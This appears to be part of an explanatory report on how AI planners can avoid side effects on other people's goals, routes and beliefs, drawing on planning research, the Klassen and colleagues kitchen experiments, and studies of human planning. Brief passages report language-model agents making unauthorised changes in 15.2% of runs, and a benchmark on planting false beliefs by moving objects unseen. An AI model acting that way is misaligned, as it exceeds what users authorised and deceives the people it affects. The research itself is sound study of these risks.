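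*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, an earlier workshop paper by Klassen and McIlraith, compares this plan, here called the shared plan, with another that also uses three cleanings. In this second plan, the beaver plan, the truck cleans cells near the beaver instead, which keeps both the tree and the wood within reach but cuts the raccoon off from the fountain. Saving all three goals would take four cleaned cells. Each plan loses one goal, so the two tie if the truck counts only goal side effects. If it counts policy side effects, it chooses the beaver plan, because that plan breaks one policy and the shared plan breaks two.

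Klassen and McIlraith give two reasons for preserving a particular route as well as the goal. It saves the other agent the effort of making a new plan, and the other agent may not know that the old one has stopped working.

How strictly a bystander has to stick to a route depends on the definition. In the workshop paper, the bystander's exact sequence of actions has to work from its first step. Suppose a cleaner plans to unlock the storeroom, go in and take the mop. If a robot leaves the storeroom unlocked, and unlocking requires a locked door, the sequence fails at once, even though the cleaner's job has become easier.

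The 2022 paper avoids this by turning the sequence into a more flexible policy. The method works backwards from the goal to determine which facts must be true for the last action to succeed, then for the last two actions, and so on. In any state, the policy picks up the plan at the latest point from which the rest of it works. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that such a policy reaches the goal exactly when the goal is already true or some final part of the plan still works. The cleaner can now skip the unlocking and walk in. But the policy can't add steps to the original plan, so it fails if the robot leaves a crate in front of the door, because no step in that plan moves a crate.

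### Twelve planning problems

Klassen and colleagues tested these definitions on the wildlife problem and on problems adapted from planning competitions. According to the appendix, the agents are aircraft carrying passengers in zenotravel, robots painting a floor in floortile, and hoists moving crates in storage. In floortile, robots can't stand on painted tiles, so one robot's finished work can block another robot.

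The paper compares ordinary planning, which ignores side effects, with planning that minimises lost goals or broken policies. To make a standard planner minimise broken policies, the paper adds bookkeeping actions that require the planner to check off every policy on a list after reaching the AI's own goal. Checking off a policy that still works has zero cost, and checking off a broken one has a cost equal to its weight. The complete plan with the lowest cost therefore breaks as few policies as possible.

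The version for goals takes more steps. After the planner reaches the AI's goal, it stores a copy of the state. For each bystander in turn, it then looks for any sequence of that agent's actions that reaches the listed goal, restoring the stored state before each new attempt. If it finds a sequence, the goal counts as safe. The computation therefore assumes an ideal bystander, because the AI's planner finds the new route but the bystander later has to find it without the planner.

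The results below combine the counts of side effects with the planning times. All weights were 1.

| Problem | Policies listed | Goals listed | Goals lost, ordinary plan | Policies broken, ordinary plan | Policies broken, policy-preserving plan | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, policy-preserving | Seconds, goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 38.0 |
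| zeno-a | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 23.3 |
| zeno-b | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 24.6 |
| zeno-c | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| floortile-a | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 56.4 |
| floortile-b | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 54.6 |
| floortile-c | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 97.2 |
| storage-a | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| storage-b | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
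| storage-c | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| storage-c2 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 48.8 | 21.0 |
| storage-c3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 159.3 | 53.7 |

In seven of the twelve rows, the ordinary plan left every listed goal reachable but broke between two and five of the listed policies. Across those seven rows, it broke 26 of the 34 listed policies. In floortile-a, floortile-b and storage-b, it broke every listed policy while both listed goals stayed reachable.

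A goal score can't be lower than 0, so the ordinary plans in these seven rows already qualify as goal-preserving. An AI penalized only for lost goals would have had no reason to change them. Klassen and colleagues did not report how many policies broke under the plans found by their goal-preserving planner, so those plans may have broken more or fewer policies than the ordinary ones.

Policy-preserving plans reduced the number of broken policies from 26 to 6, and to none in five of the seven rows. In floortile-c, the number fell from eight to one. But in zeno-a they saved only one of the four policies that the ordinary plan broke, and in zeno-c and storage-c they saved none. Because the policy-preserving planner finds the lowest possible score, the remaining damage was unavoidable for an AI that had to complete its task.

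We can infer little about homes and offices from these frequencies, because Klassen and colleagues chose domains in which agents could get in each other's way, and the bystanders are simulated aircraft, robots and hoists with policies from a list. The twelve rows contain only ten separate problems, since storage-c2 and storage-c3 are storage-c with irrelevant objects added to test speed. Still, the results did not require a contrived example such as a maze of unmarked doors. On lightly adapted competition problems, plans from an off-the-shelf planner broke most of the listed routes but left every listed goal reachable.

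Ordinary planning took about half a second. In the ten separate problems, policy-preserving planning took 5 to 10 seconds and goal-preserving planning took 14 to 97. Translating each problem into the form with bookkeeping actions took up to 18 seconds more. On the two enlarged storage problems, policy-preserving planning was slower than goal-preserving planning. Klassen and colleagues used a different planner for the goal-preserving version, so the times are only roughly comparable. Still, checking a known route is usually easier than searching for a new one, so protecting people's actual routes can take less computing than protecting their goals, once somebody has supplied the routes.

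### Why counting changes or violations doesn't solve the problem

Klassen and colleagues also tested whether an AI could leave people's routes alone without knowing them, by changing as little as possible. Their planner minimises the number of facts that differ at the end, not counting changes the AI's goal called for. In the seven rows discussed above, it broke 22 policies, compared with 26 for the ordinary plans and 6 for the policy-preserving ones. In floortile-a, it reduced the number of unrequested changes from six to two, but it made a goal unreachable that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

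Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) extended this count of changed facts in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*. They point out that Klassen and colleagues minimise side effects however long or costly the AI's own plan becomes, and they add a weight that lets a designer trade the number of changed facts against the plan's cost. In their example, a truck delivers two packages and can finish either at its starting point or somewhere else, at the same cost. Finishing elsewhere changes two more facts, since the truck is no longer at its starting point and is now in a new place. The count rises by two whether the starting point was a depot where the next driver expects to find the truck or a lay-by that nobody uses.

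Tests of current AI agents count unauthorised changes rather than measuring how an agent's actions affect everyone else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted a side effect whenever a model made a change it had no authority to make, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting an unintended recipient. This happened in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which the model achieved the user's goal. Authorisation is easier to check than the effect on everyone else, but an authorised change can still make things harder for other people. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent might give every file a sensible new name without moving it. The change is authorised and every file is still reachable, but a colleague who relied on the old names has to search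 for them.

The definitions of goal and policy side effects also leave out some harms. Klassen and colleagues count a goal as safe if the bystander can reach it at all, even by a route a hundred times longer. They mention adding costs to the definition, and their conference slides list higher costs for other agents as future work. They also compare only the situations before and after the AI's whole plan. A robot that blocks the corridor all morning and clears it just before finishing therefore causes neither kind of side effect under these definitions. Klassen and McIlraith discuss a similar case, where a robot leaves the front door open throughout a shopping trip and locks it on returning. They define a measure that adds up the changes at every step of the plan, but leave computing it to future work.

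Protecting the listed goals can also harm goals that aren't on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may disturb its surroundings further to preserve the options it has been told about. The same danger applies to a list of policies. If the list includes only the beaver's routes, the truck may use all three cleanings on them.

### Perfect replanning and no replanning

Measuring goal side effects amounts to assuming that a bystander whose usual route fails will replan perfectly and find any route that remains, while measuring policy side effects amounts to assuming that the bystander can't replan at all.

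Let q be the probability that the bystander finds a remaining route. If the AI breaks the bystander's policy but leaves the goal reachable, the expected loss is (1 − q) times the goal's value. The goal measure amounts to setting q to 1, which gives a loss of 0, and the policy measure amounts to setting q to 0, which gives a loss equal to the goal's full value.

The policy measure assumes a bystander who can't replan, and the clinic patient comes close to that. When the robot blocks the corridor, a patient who couldn't replan would lose all 90, and the real patient loses about 80 because the shortcut is so hard to follow. If the building had a second signposted corridor that took 12 minutes, the patient would follow the signs and lose only 2, but the policy measure would still count a loss of 90. How often people find another way depends on the person and on the route that remains, and experiments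 are needed to measure how far they fall short.

Choosing either extreme can lead the AI to the wrong plan. In the truck example, if the raccoon is as likely to act next as the beaver, and the beaver is equally likely to want the tree or the wood, then the fountain has a weight of 1/2, and the tree and the wood have 1/4 each. The beaver plan cuts off the fountain, for an expected loss of 1/2. The shared plan cuts off the wood and requires the raccoon to find a new path, for an expected loss of 1/4 + (1 − q)/2. The shared plan is better if the raccoon finds the new path more than half the time.

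Whatever q is, a truck that uses the goal measure picks the shared plan, because it counts a loss of 1/4 for that plan and 1/2 for the beaver plan. A truck that uses the policy measure always picks the beaver plan, because it counts a loss of 3/4 for the shared plan. If the raccoon is resourceful, the policy measure leads the truck to take the fountain away completely to keep the beaver's usual paths open. If the raccoon is a creature of habit, the goal measure leads the truck to leave open a detour that the raccoon will probably never find, and the beaver loses its path to the wood.

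Replanning also takes time and effort when it succeeds. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an AI agent whose plan breaks partway through. Under the model's assumptions, the agent should repair the plan if the damage is slight, make a new one if it is extensive, and give up if even a new plan is worth less than the resources it requires. The model is about what an agent should do, not what people do, but similar reasoning applies to a bystander. Suppose a new plan is worth V, finding it reduces that value by c, and giving up is worth W. A bystander who chooses well gets the larger of V − c and W. If c is 0, the bystander gets the full value of the best remaining route, as the goal measure assumes. If c is very large, the bystander gives up, as the policy measure assumes. With the second signposted corridor, V is 88. If the patient spent 15 minutes asking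 around before finding it, the patient would get 73, a loss of 17.

In Tewari's model, the damage also depends on how the steps of a plan rely on each other. If each of n steps needs the one before it, breaking one at random makes the agent recheck (n + 1)/2 steps on average, including the broken one. That is 5.5 steps for the ten junctions of the shortcut, whereas with ten unrelated errands the agent rechecks only the 1 that broke. A robot that moves a single object can therefore disrupt a long routine much more than a list of separate chores, even if every goal remains reachable in both cases.

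A model of a real bystander has to allow for both habit and replanning. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a model in which a person follows a habitual policy with some probability and otherwise plans imperfectly, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. In the clinic, a patient acting from habit would walk to the blocked corridor and get no further, while one who stopped to plan might try the unmarked doors and occasionally get through.

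## What is missed when the AI assumes that people know everything it knows?

A patient who walks up to a pallet in the corridor finds out that the way is blocked, but people often get no such warning. If a robot moves the key to the medicine cabinet from its hook into a drawer while everybody is out, the next person who needs the cabinet may plan flawlessly and still fail to open it, because they don't know where the key is.

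As with the note beside the boiler, a penalty that assumes full knowledge is hardly affected by mislabelling. If the robot swaps the labels on the salt and the sugar, a person who knows what is in each jar can cook exactly as well as before. V* therefore doesn't change, and the robot receives no penalty even when people who trust the labels spoil their puddings.

The planning shortfall therefore has two parts. With V* and Vᵖ as before, let Vᵏ be the value under the best policy for somebody who has seen only what this person has seen. Then

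V* − Vᵖ = (V* − Vᵏ) + (Vᵏ − Vᵖ)

The first bracket is the cost of missing knowledge, and the second is the cost of planning badly with the knowledge one has.

For example, suppose a safe has a three-digit code, its contents are worth 100 to a resident, and each attempt at the code costs 1. The resident hasn't memorised the code but keeps it on a slip of paper nearby, so the safe is worth 99 to them. A robot then throws the paper away. Trying codes until one works would take 500.5 attempts on average, and trying only some of them would also lead to an expected loss, so the resident's best plan is to leave the safe shut. Vᵏ therefore falls from 99 to 0, but V* stays at 99 because a planner who knows the full state knows the code.

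This resident planned perfectly and still lost 99. A stubborn resident who kept trying codes would end up with −400.5 on average, and only the additional loss would come from bad planning.

Counting lost goals or broken policies doesn't show whether the resident knows the safe's code. Dialling the right three digits still opens the safe, so the goal still counts as reachable and the policy as working. A designer could fix this by making "the resident knows the code" a requirement for dialling. Moore (1980) considered that fix in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* and found it too narrow. The designer would need another such requirement for phone numbers and another for the location of every object somebody might want to move, with nothing to connect them.

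### Having a plan and knowing it

Moore wanted a general account of what a person has to know to act. AI systems of the time typically assumed that a person can achieve a result if they are physically able to perform some action that would bring it about. By that standard, almost anybody can open any safe, since they can turn a dial to the right numbers.

Under Moore's stricter definition, a person can achieve a goal by an action only if they know which action it is and that performing it will achieve the goal. Someone without the combination to a safe may know that dialling it would open the safe, but not know which way to turn the dial. Everyday instructions can fail in the same way, as when a robot is told to move "my favorite block" back to its original position and doesn't know which block or position that is.

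For a plan with several steps, Moore requires only that the person know what to do first and know that they will know what to do at each later step. The resident with the slip of paper meets this requirement because reading the paper will supply the digits. The robot removes that step by throwing the paper away.

*A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) described most AI work on planning as assuming that the planner has complete knowledge of the problem. A side-effect penalty based on V* and the full state extends this assumption to everyone who shares the building.

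Later logicians gave a precise rule for which plans a person can follow. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, imagine a robber in a bank vault who doesn't know the code to the safe. A wrong code traps the robber inside. Typing 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on would always work, but the robber can't follow this plan because the vault looks the same whatever the code is. A plan that somebody can follow, which logicians call a uniform strategy, has to prescribe the same action in all situations that they can't tell apart.

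An AI that calculates V* from the full state takes the maximum over all plans, including plans like the robber's list of codes. Restricting the maximum to uniform strategies would help, but not enough. Suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and leaves. Then "type 23087, whatever you see" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe. The robber knows that some such strategy would work, but not which one.

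Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, which the table applies to the resident's safe.

| Level of ability | Example |
|---|---|
| The person has a plan they can follow and knows which plan it is | The resident has read the code |
| The person knows that such a plan exists, but not which one it is | The resident knows that one of the 1,000 codes opens the safe |
| Such a plan exists, whether or not the person knows it | The resident wrongly thinks the lock is broken |
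| The person might happen to do the right thing, though no plan they can follow guarantees it | Somebody will reset the code at random before the resident gets there |

V* with full knowledge requires only the bottom row, so a robot can move a resident from the top row to the bottom one without reducing V*. The middle rows aren't safe standards either. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that a robber who has no uniform strategy before the banker sets the code "magically" gets one afterwards, without having learned anything.

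Not knowing the right plan matters more when a wrong guess has worse consequences. If the medicine key is in one of three drawers, the person knows they can open all three, which takes perhaps half a minute. In the vault, a person who guesses wrong can't try again.

A false belief is worse than not knowing. The logic of Jamroga and Ågotnes leaves this case out, because in it the real situation is always among those an agent considers possible. Someone who is sure that the key is on its hook, when it is really in a drawer, has ruled out the real situation and won't open any drawers until they find the hook empty.

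### Side effects on knowledge and belief

*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop paper that Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith expanded in 2023, brought this problem into research on side effects. An epistemic side effect is a change to what somebody knows or believes that was not explicitly part of the AI's objective. Since knowledge has to be true, an AI can destroy it by changing the facts while the person's belief stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, somebody secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and the person who was saving it for after dinner still believes it is there.

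They describe three kinds of epistemic side effect. An AI can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that onlookers misread, or by changing the world unseen, as with the cake. It can cause ignorance, such as by putting things in unknown places. And it can do harm by creating a true belief. Suppose Bob thinks the mall is closed but would be safe to visit if it were open. A virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, so he goes and catches a disease that is spreading there.

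McIlraith argued in a 2023 talk that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because they are harder to detect. Nobody can inspect a belief the way they can a broken vase.

To penalize such effects, the robot needs a value that depends on what the person has seen. In the kitchen with the mugs on the right, suppose Ann watched the robot put them there, while Ben last saw them on the left. The kitchen is in the same state for both, but its value is 0.73 for Ann, who walks straight to the mugs, and 0.53 for Ben, who tries the left-hand cupboard first. If V depends only on the state, it gives both people the same value, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

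Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that such a value is generally undefined. A person's history, h, is everything they have observed and done so far, and their policy π chooses actions on the basis of h. To calculate a value from the state s alone, one needs the probability that the person takes action a in that state:

Pr(a | s) = Σ Pr(h | s) × π(a; h)

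The sum is over all possible histories, so it requires the probability of each history given the state. But the mugs could be on the right on the first morning or the thousandth, so the histories can be any length, and no single probability distribution covers them all. Fixing the time gives a definite number, but it is still an average over people like Ann and people like Ben.

The solution is a history-state value, V(h, s), which is the expected total reward when a person follows their policy from state s after history h. It depends on both because the person chooses actions based on the history, while the state affects what those actions lead to. The same kitchen can have a value of 0.73 with Ann's history and 0.53 with Ben's.

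Baisero and Amato developed this to train AI agents rather than to protect people. Their experiments show how much the history can matter. In one task, an agent reaches a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and can find out which is which by visiting a priest first. An estimate based on the state alone gave the fork the same value whether or not the agent had seen the priest. Across eight navigation tasks, agents that learned from such estimates did well in only one. In the other seven, they failed, settled slowly on a worse policy or became unstable. Agents that learned from V(h, s) were among the best in all eight.

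Klassen and colleagues put this value into the reward from *Be Considerate*, where α₂ is the weight on other people's value. The reward at the last step becomes

α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(h, s′)

Here h is what the human observed while the robot worked. The robot can now improve the human's prospects by changing the kitchen or by changing what the human sees. Moving the mugs does little harm if the human watches, but if the human sees nothing, h is empty and the human will act on old information.

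### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen with a fridge, an oven and two cupboards. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a human comes in. The human can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. The robot and the human each lose 1 point for every action they take.

The experiment compares three robots. The first considers only its own task. The second also considers the human's value, but calculates it as if the human could see everything. The third uses the history-state value of a human who can't see everything. The table gives the human's extra loss after each robot has used the kitchen.

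| What the robot considers | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | 7 | 0 | Unbounded | 10 | 8 |
| A human who sees everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| A human who sees only part of the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In A and B, the cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both, and can leave them in either cupboard when it has finished. The human wants either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot considers each equally likely. The human looks first where the items used to be, then in the other cupboard if they aren't there.

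The first robot leaves everything in the corner because that is quickest. In A, the human wants the dishes, looks on the right first, then has to go to the corner, and loses 7. The second robot leaves everything on the right, where a human who could see everything would reach it in fewer steps. In B, the human wants the utensils, goes to the corner first, and loses 1. Although the second robot took the human into account, it moved the utensils somewhere the human didn't know to look.

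The third robot puts everything back where it was, which takes 4 extra steps. If it left everything in the corner, the human would lose 7 half the time, or 3.5 on average. Klassen and colleagues set α₂ to 4.01, so this counts as a loss of about 14 to the robot, which is more than the 4 it would save.

In D, the floor is wet, which the human can't see, but there is a warning sign. If the robot drives over the sign, the sign falls, and the human slips and loses 10. The second robot knocks the sign over because it assumes the human sees everything and would notice the wet floor without it. The third robot takes 2 extra steps to go round the sign.

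In E, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food but not that it has expired, and loses 3 points for the time spent on it and another 5 by getting sick. The third robot spends one step closing the door. An all-seeing human would know about the food and its age whether the door was open or shut, so the second robot has no reason to close it. In both D and E, the robot that considered an all-seeing human protected the real human no better than one that ignored the human.

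It is slightly uncomfortable that the robot succeeds in E by keeping somebody uninformed. The same need can arise outside this kitchen. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) proves that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes limit what the person observes.

### Why the wrong model was safe in experiment C

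Experiment C repeats A with a human who looks in only one cupboard. The workshop paper calls this policy suboptimal, and it is the only clear case of poor planning in the five experiments. After the first robot has moved the dishes to the corner, the human looks on the right, finds nothing and never completes the task, so the loss has no limit. The same false belief led to a loss of 7 in A, and the whole difference comes from how the human plans.

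The third robot didn't know about this and still expected the human to try the second cupboard. Its model of the human was wrong, but the human lost nothing. The modelled human and the real one differ only in what they do after a failed search, and the first search succeeded because the dishes were back in their usual place. Putting things where people expect them is safe for anyone who looks there first, however badly they would cope with not finding them.

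But the robot put things back only because the modelled loss was large enough, not because it had a rule to do so. Suppose the two cupboards had been side by side, so that a second look would have taken the modelled human only 1 extra step. The average loss would have been 0.5, which the robot would have counted as about 2. Since that is less than the 4 steps it would have saved, the robot would have left everything in the corner. The real human, who never looks twice, would have gone without dishes.

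The second robot's score of 0 in C is partly luck. It had left everything on the right, and this human happened to want the dishes, which had been there all along. If the one-cupboard human had wanted the utensils, they would have found the corner cupboard empty and given up, and the loss would again have been unbounded.

### What the kitchen leaves out

Klassen and colleagues designed each kitchen scenario to illustrate a property of their method, so we can't infer from five zeros in a row how often it would succeed elsewhere. They also wrote the human policies by hand, and the robot's model of the human was accurate except in C.

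The workshop paper suggests that a robot could find such policies itself by sampling goals the human may have, restricting itself to what the human can observe, and using reinforcement learning to learn how to reach each goal. This would remove the assumption that people know everything but keep the assumption that they plan well. This training should produce a policy like that of the human in A, who tries the second cupboard, and not like that of the human in C.

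The robot in these experiments also sees everything, including the wet floor and the date on the food. A real robot that doesn't know the food has expired has no reason to close the cupboard. The human arrives only after the robot has finished, so the two never get in each other's way or have a chance to talk.

The method also doesn't represent beliefs explicitly. Beliefs affect the robot's reward only through the human's policy, so a false belief doesn't reduce the robot's reward unless it lowers the reward the human can expect. If the robot's list of possible goals leaves out the medicine cabinet, the robot can hide the key without penalty. The method has trouble, too, with goals that are about knowing something, such as finding out where the key is.

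Explicit models of belief have a different weakness. In classical logics of knowledge, as Klassen and colleagues note, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, whereas people miss inferences, forget things and contradict themselves. Suppose a resident knows that the robot puts everything metal in the bottom drawer and that the key is metal. In such a logic, the resident knows where the key is, but a real resident who hasn't put the two facts together will look on the hook.

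### Tracking beliefs explicitly

In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith built a planner that tracks the physical facts and its estimate of what each agent believes. Besides its main goal, the planner has weighted preferences about those beliefs. It reaches the goal and tries to satisfy the preferences with the greatest total weight. A designer can write a preference by hand, such as that Bob knows where an object is, or generate a general set, such as that everybody has a true belief about every fact.

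Klassen and colleagues tested the planner on puzzles in which agents move around and share secrets. In one puzzle with eight agents, the planner reached its goal in 4 steps when it had no preferences about beliefs. With a preference for true beliefs, it took 19 steps and produced 63 of the 64 possible true beliefs. In another puzzle, it produced only 37 of 64 within its time limit, although a better plan existed. The paper doesn't report how many true beliefs the short plans produced, so it is hard to tell how many the extra steps added.

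A preference for true beliefs would discourage the robot from hiding the medicine key even if nobody had listed the cabinet as a goal. But it could backfire in experiment E, where it would favour leaving the cupboard open because the human would then correctly believe there was food inside. Also, if all beliefs are weighted equally, a false belief about a stapler counts as much as one about a wet floor.

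Several recent projects let a robot correct a person's false belief instead of avoiding the change that caused it. In *MindPower* (2025), an AI agent may see that somebody has taken an object out of the room, but not where it went. The right response is to tell the person who comes back that the object has moved. This replaces a false belief with ignorance, which is usually an improvement, because a person who knows something is missing will start looking for it.

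These projects differ on which false beliefs to correct. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) estimates where a person thinks things are and lists the objects the person is wrong about. A language model then picks out those that matter for the person's current activity. *MindHelper* (2026) is stricter, and has the robot stay silent about a false belief until that belief stops somebody from finishing a task. Like the history-state value, this rule ignores harmless false beliefs, but it also requires the person to get stuck before the robot speaks up.

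A side-effect penalty has to work earlier, when the robot is deciding where to put the key. The robot must then predict what someone who isn't in the room will go on believing. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests language models on household stories in which moving an object doesn't change an absent person's belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can use the same fact to plant a belief. The solution to one of its puzzles is to send Olivia to the cafeteria before moving the laptop, so that she doesn't know it has gone. Klassen and colleagues had warned in the workshop paper that methods for avoiding harmful changes to beliefs could also help someone cause them.

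## How far do real people fall short of the best available plan?

In the clinic example, the patient takes the wrong door at one junction in five, which is an invented rate. Psychologists have measured how well people plan in games and mazes. Economists and health researchers have measured what people do when an office or a pharmacy closes and a slightly less convenient one stays open. None of these studies involves an AI with a side-effect penalty, but they are evidence about the planning shortfall, the gap between the best available plan and what people manage.

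### How far ahead people look

Finding the best plan means working out where each possible course of action leads, and there are usually too many for anyone to follow to the end. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how far ahead people plan in a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 grid, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a search program to each player's moves and used it to estimate planning depth, roughly the number of moves the player thinks ahead. The best fit was a depth of 4 to 6.

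The true planning depth may be lower. The fitted program plans the first few moves firmly and the later ones loosely, and it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop sooner, the estimated depth fell. Earlier studies also found smaller depths.

People plan better with practice. Thirty people played over five sessions, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players also use, rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, in which a player overlooks a pattern on the board. They found the same two improvements in 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. So a person can miss a good option because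 it is many steps away or because they don't notice it.

More time didn't make people play better. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and with longer limits they looked further ahead but also overlooked more. The researchers also tried predicting people's choices with a perfect player, which always makes an objectively correct move, but its predictions were worse than the fitted program's.

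People don't always plan the same number of steps ahead. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people collected gems in problems that required them to look between 1 and 8 steps ahead. At every level, their first attempts best matched those of a simulated planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. This counts against the idea that people can't plan more than a few steps ahead, although it doesn't mean they always found the solution.

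In both studies, people could get used to the task. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) concludes that people think quickly and shallowly about an unfamiliar game. It contrasts them with an expert model that searches about five moves deep, a depth taken from van Opheusden's players after hours of practice. Somebody whose usual route has just disappeared is probably more like someone new to a game, so measurements of practised planners may understate how far people fall short when it matters for a side-effect penalty.

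### Leaving things out

People also make planning easier by ignoring most of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe this as choosing a construal, a simplified picture that includes only some of the relevant causes and effects. One such fact might be that the couch will stop anybody who backs into it. They score a construal c as

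value of c = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan according to the simplified picture, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, and |c| is the number of facts in the picture. A fact is worth including only if it improves the plan by more than the effort of thinking about it. In the paper's example, someone drags a coffee table across a living room without considering the couch, and stumbles over it.

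To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes. Each maze had seven differently arranged obstacles, all in plain view, so there were 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, depending on which obstacles were included. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the model predicted, they tended to be aware of the obstacles worth including and much less aware of the rest. In a later experiment, 78 people navigated mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but still mattered for choosing it. The model also predicted which obstacles people would remember in these mazes, so they weren't simply recalling whatever they had passed.

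Ho and colleagues interpret this as a good use of limited effort, and it may be. Somebody who ignores five of the seven obstacles can still take the shortest path. But optimal value has no term for |c|, so it doesn't account for the effort of thinking, and a person who makes the best possible use of their attention can still fall short of it.

A construal is also based on the maze as it was when the person formed it. If a gap then closes, an obstacle that was safe to ignore may block the only way through, and the person has to look at the maze again. The experiments don't measure how much this hinders people, because the obstacles stayed in place while people were moving.

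### Walking across a city

*Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared people's walks with the shortest available paths, using phone-app location records of 354,720 walks by 12,251 people in Boston and San Francisco. The walks were consistently longer than necessary. The relative difference grew with distance up to about a kilometre and only slightly after that.

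People also chose different streets on the way there and on the way back. Bongiorno and colleagues tested this for pairs of places 200 to 250 metres apart that the same person had walked between many times. The difference was statistically significant for 32% of the pairs in Boston and 24% in San Francisco, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A path is equally long in both directions, so random mistakes about distance can't explain the pattern. The researchers think people favour streets that point towards their destination.

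A person who doesn't take the best route may still take one that is almost as good. In one of the paper's examples, the pedestrian walked 938 metres when the shortest path was 935. An AI that predicted the shortest path would have estimated the value of the pedestrian's route almost exactly, even though it had the streets wrong.

The paper doesn't give a single average for the extra distance, and any average would depend on which walks were included. Bongiorno and colleagues excluded walks over 80% longer than the shortest path, to remove sightseeing and exercise, which may also have removed people who were badly lost. They also excluded straight walks, where people could hardly go wrong. The app doesn't record why people chose their routes. Someone who walks an extra 50 metres to stay in the shade hasn't made a planning mistake, and falls short only if the designer's definition of the goal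 leaves out shade.

The shortfall identity implies that even a real shortfall on these walks would not bias a penalty if it stayed the same after the AI acted. Measuring the error requires changing the routes.

### When a Social Security office closes

Suppose a service closes and the next best way of getting it takes c more time and effort. An ideal planner loses at most c, because they can put in the extra time and effort or, if the goal is worth less to them than c, give up. If many people give up something worth far more than c, they fall further short of the best available plan than they did before the closure.

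This is a fairly direct test of whether optimal value understates the harm of closing an easy route. It can't test for the opposite error, in which an AI protects options that only an ideal planner could use, because researchers study closures of services that people were using. It also can't show how often a penalty would lead an AI to the wrong action. That would require measuring the harm from several possible actions in both ways and comparing the results.

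The most detailed study is Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019). Field offices of the US Social Security Administration help people apply for disability benefits, although other officials decide who is eligible. The agency closed 118 of them from 2000 onwards. It didn't choose them at random, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

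People could still apply through the next office, which was on average 10 minutes further by car or 37 minutes further by public transport. They could also apply by phone or, for one of the two main programmes, online. Yet applications fell by 10%, and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%. Two years later, applications had not recovered.

Deshpande and Li's figures let us estimate what an ideal planner would have lost. They value an application to the programme for people with a work history at $20,800, which is two years of benefits at $1,300 a month times a two-thirds chance of approval. They assume that a closure adds 15 hours to the work of applying. At $20 an hour, a rate they use elsewhere in the paper, those hours are worth $300, so an ideal planner would put them in and apply.

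Applications to this programme fell by 7%. The average loss from giving up was therefore $1,456 (7% of $20,800), nearly five times the ideal planner's loss, even before counting the extra hours of those who still applied. The 15 hours are an assumption, but a closure would have to add more than 70 for the two losses to match. Deshpande and Li express the same gap as an implied value of time, with people behaving as if an hour were worth about $100, far more than most of them could earn.

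Most of the people who gave up would apparently have been approved if they had applied, so poor odds don't seem to justify their decision. In an average postal area, a closure led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals per quarter. However, some of the missing approvals may belong to people who applied with less help and failed.

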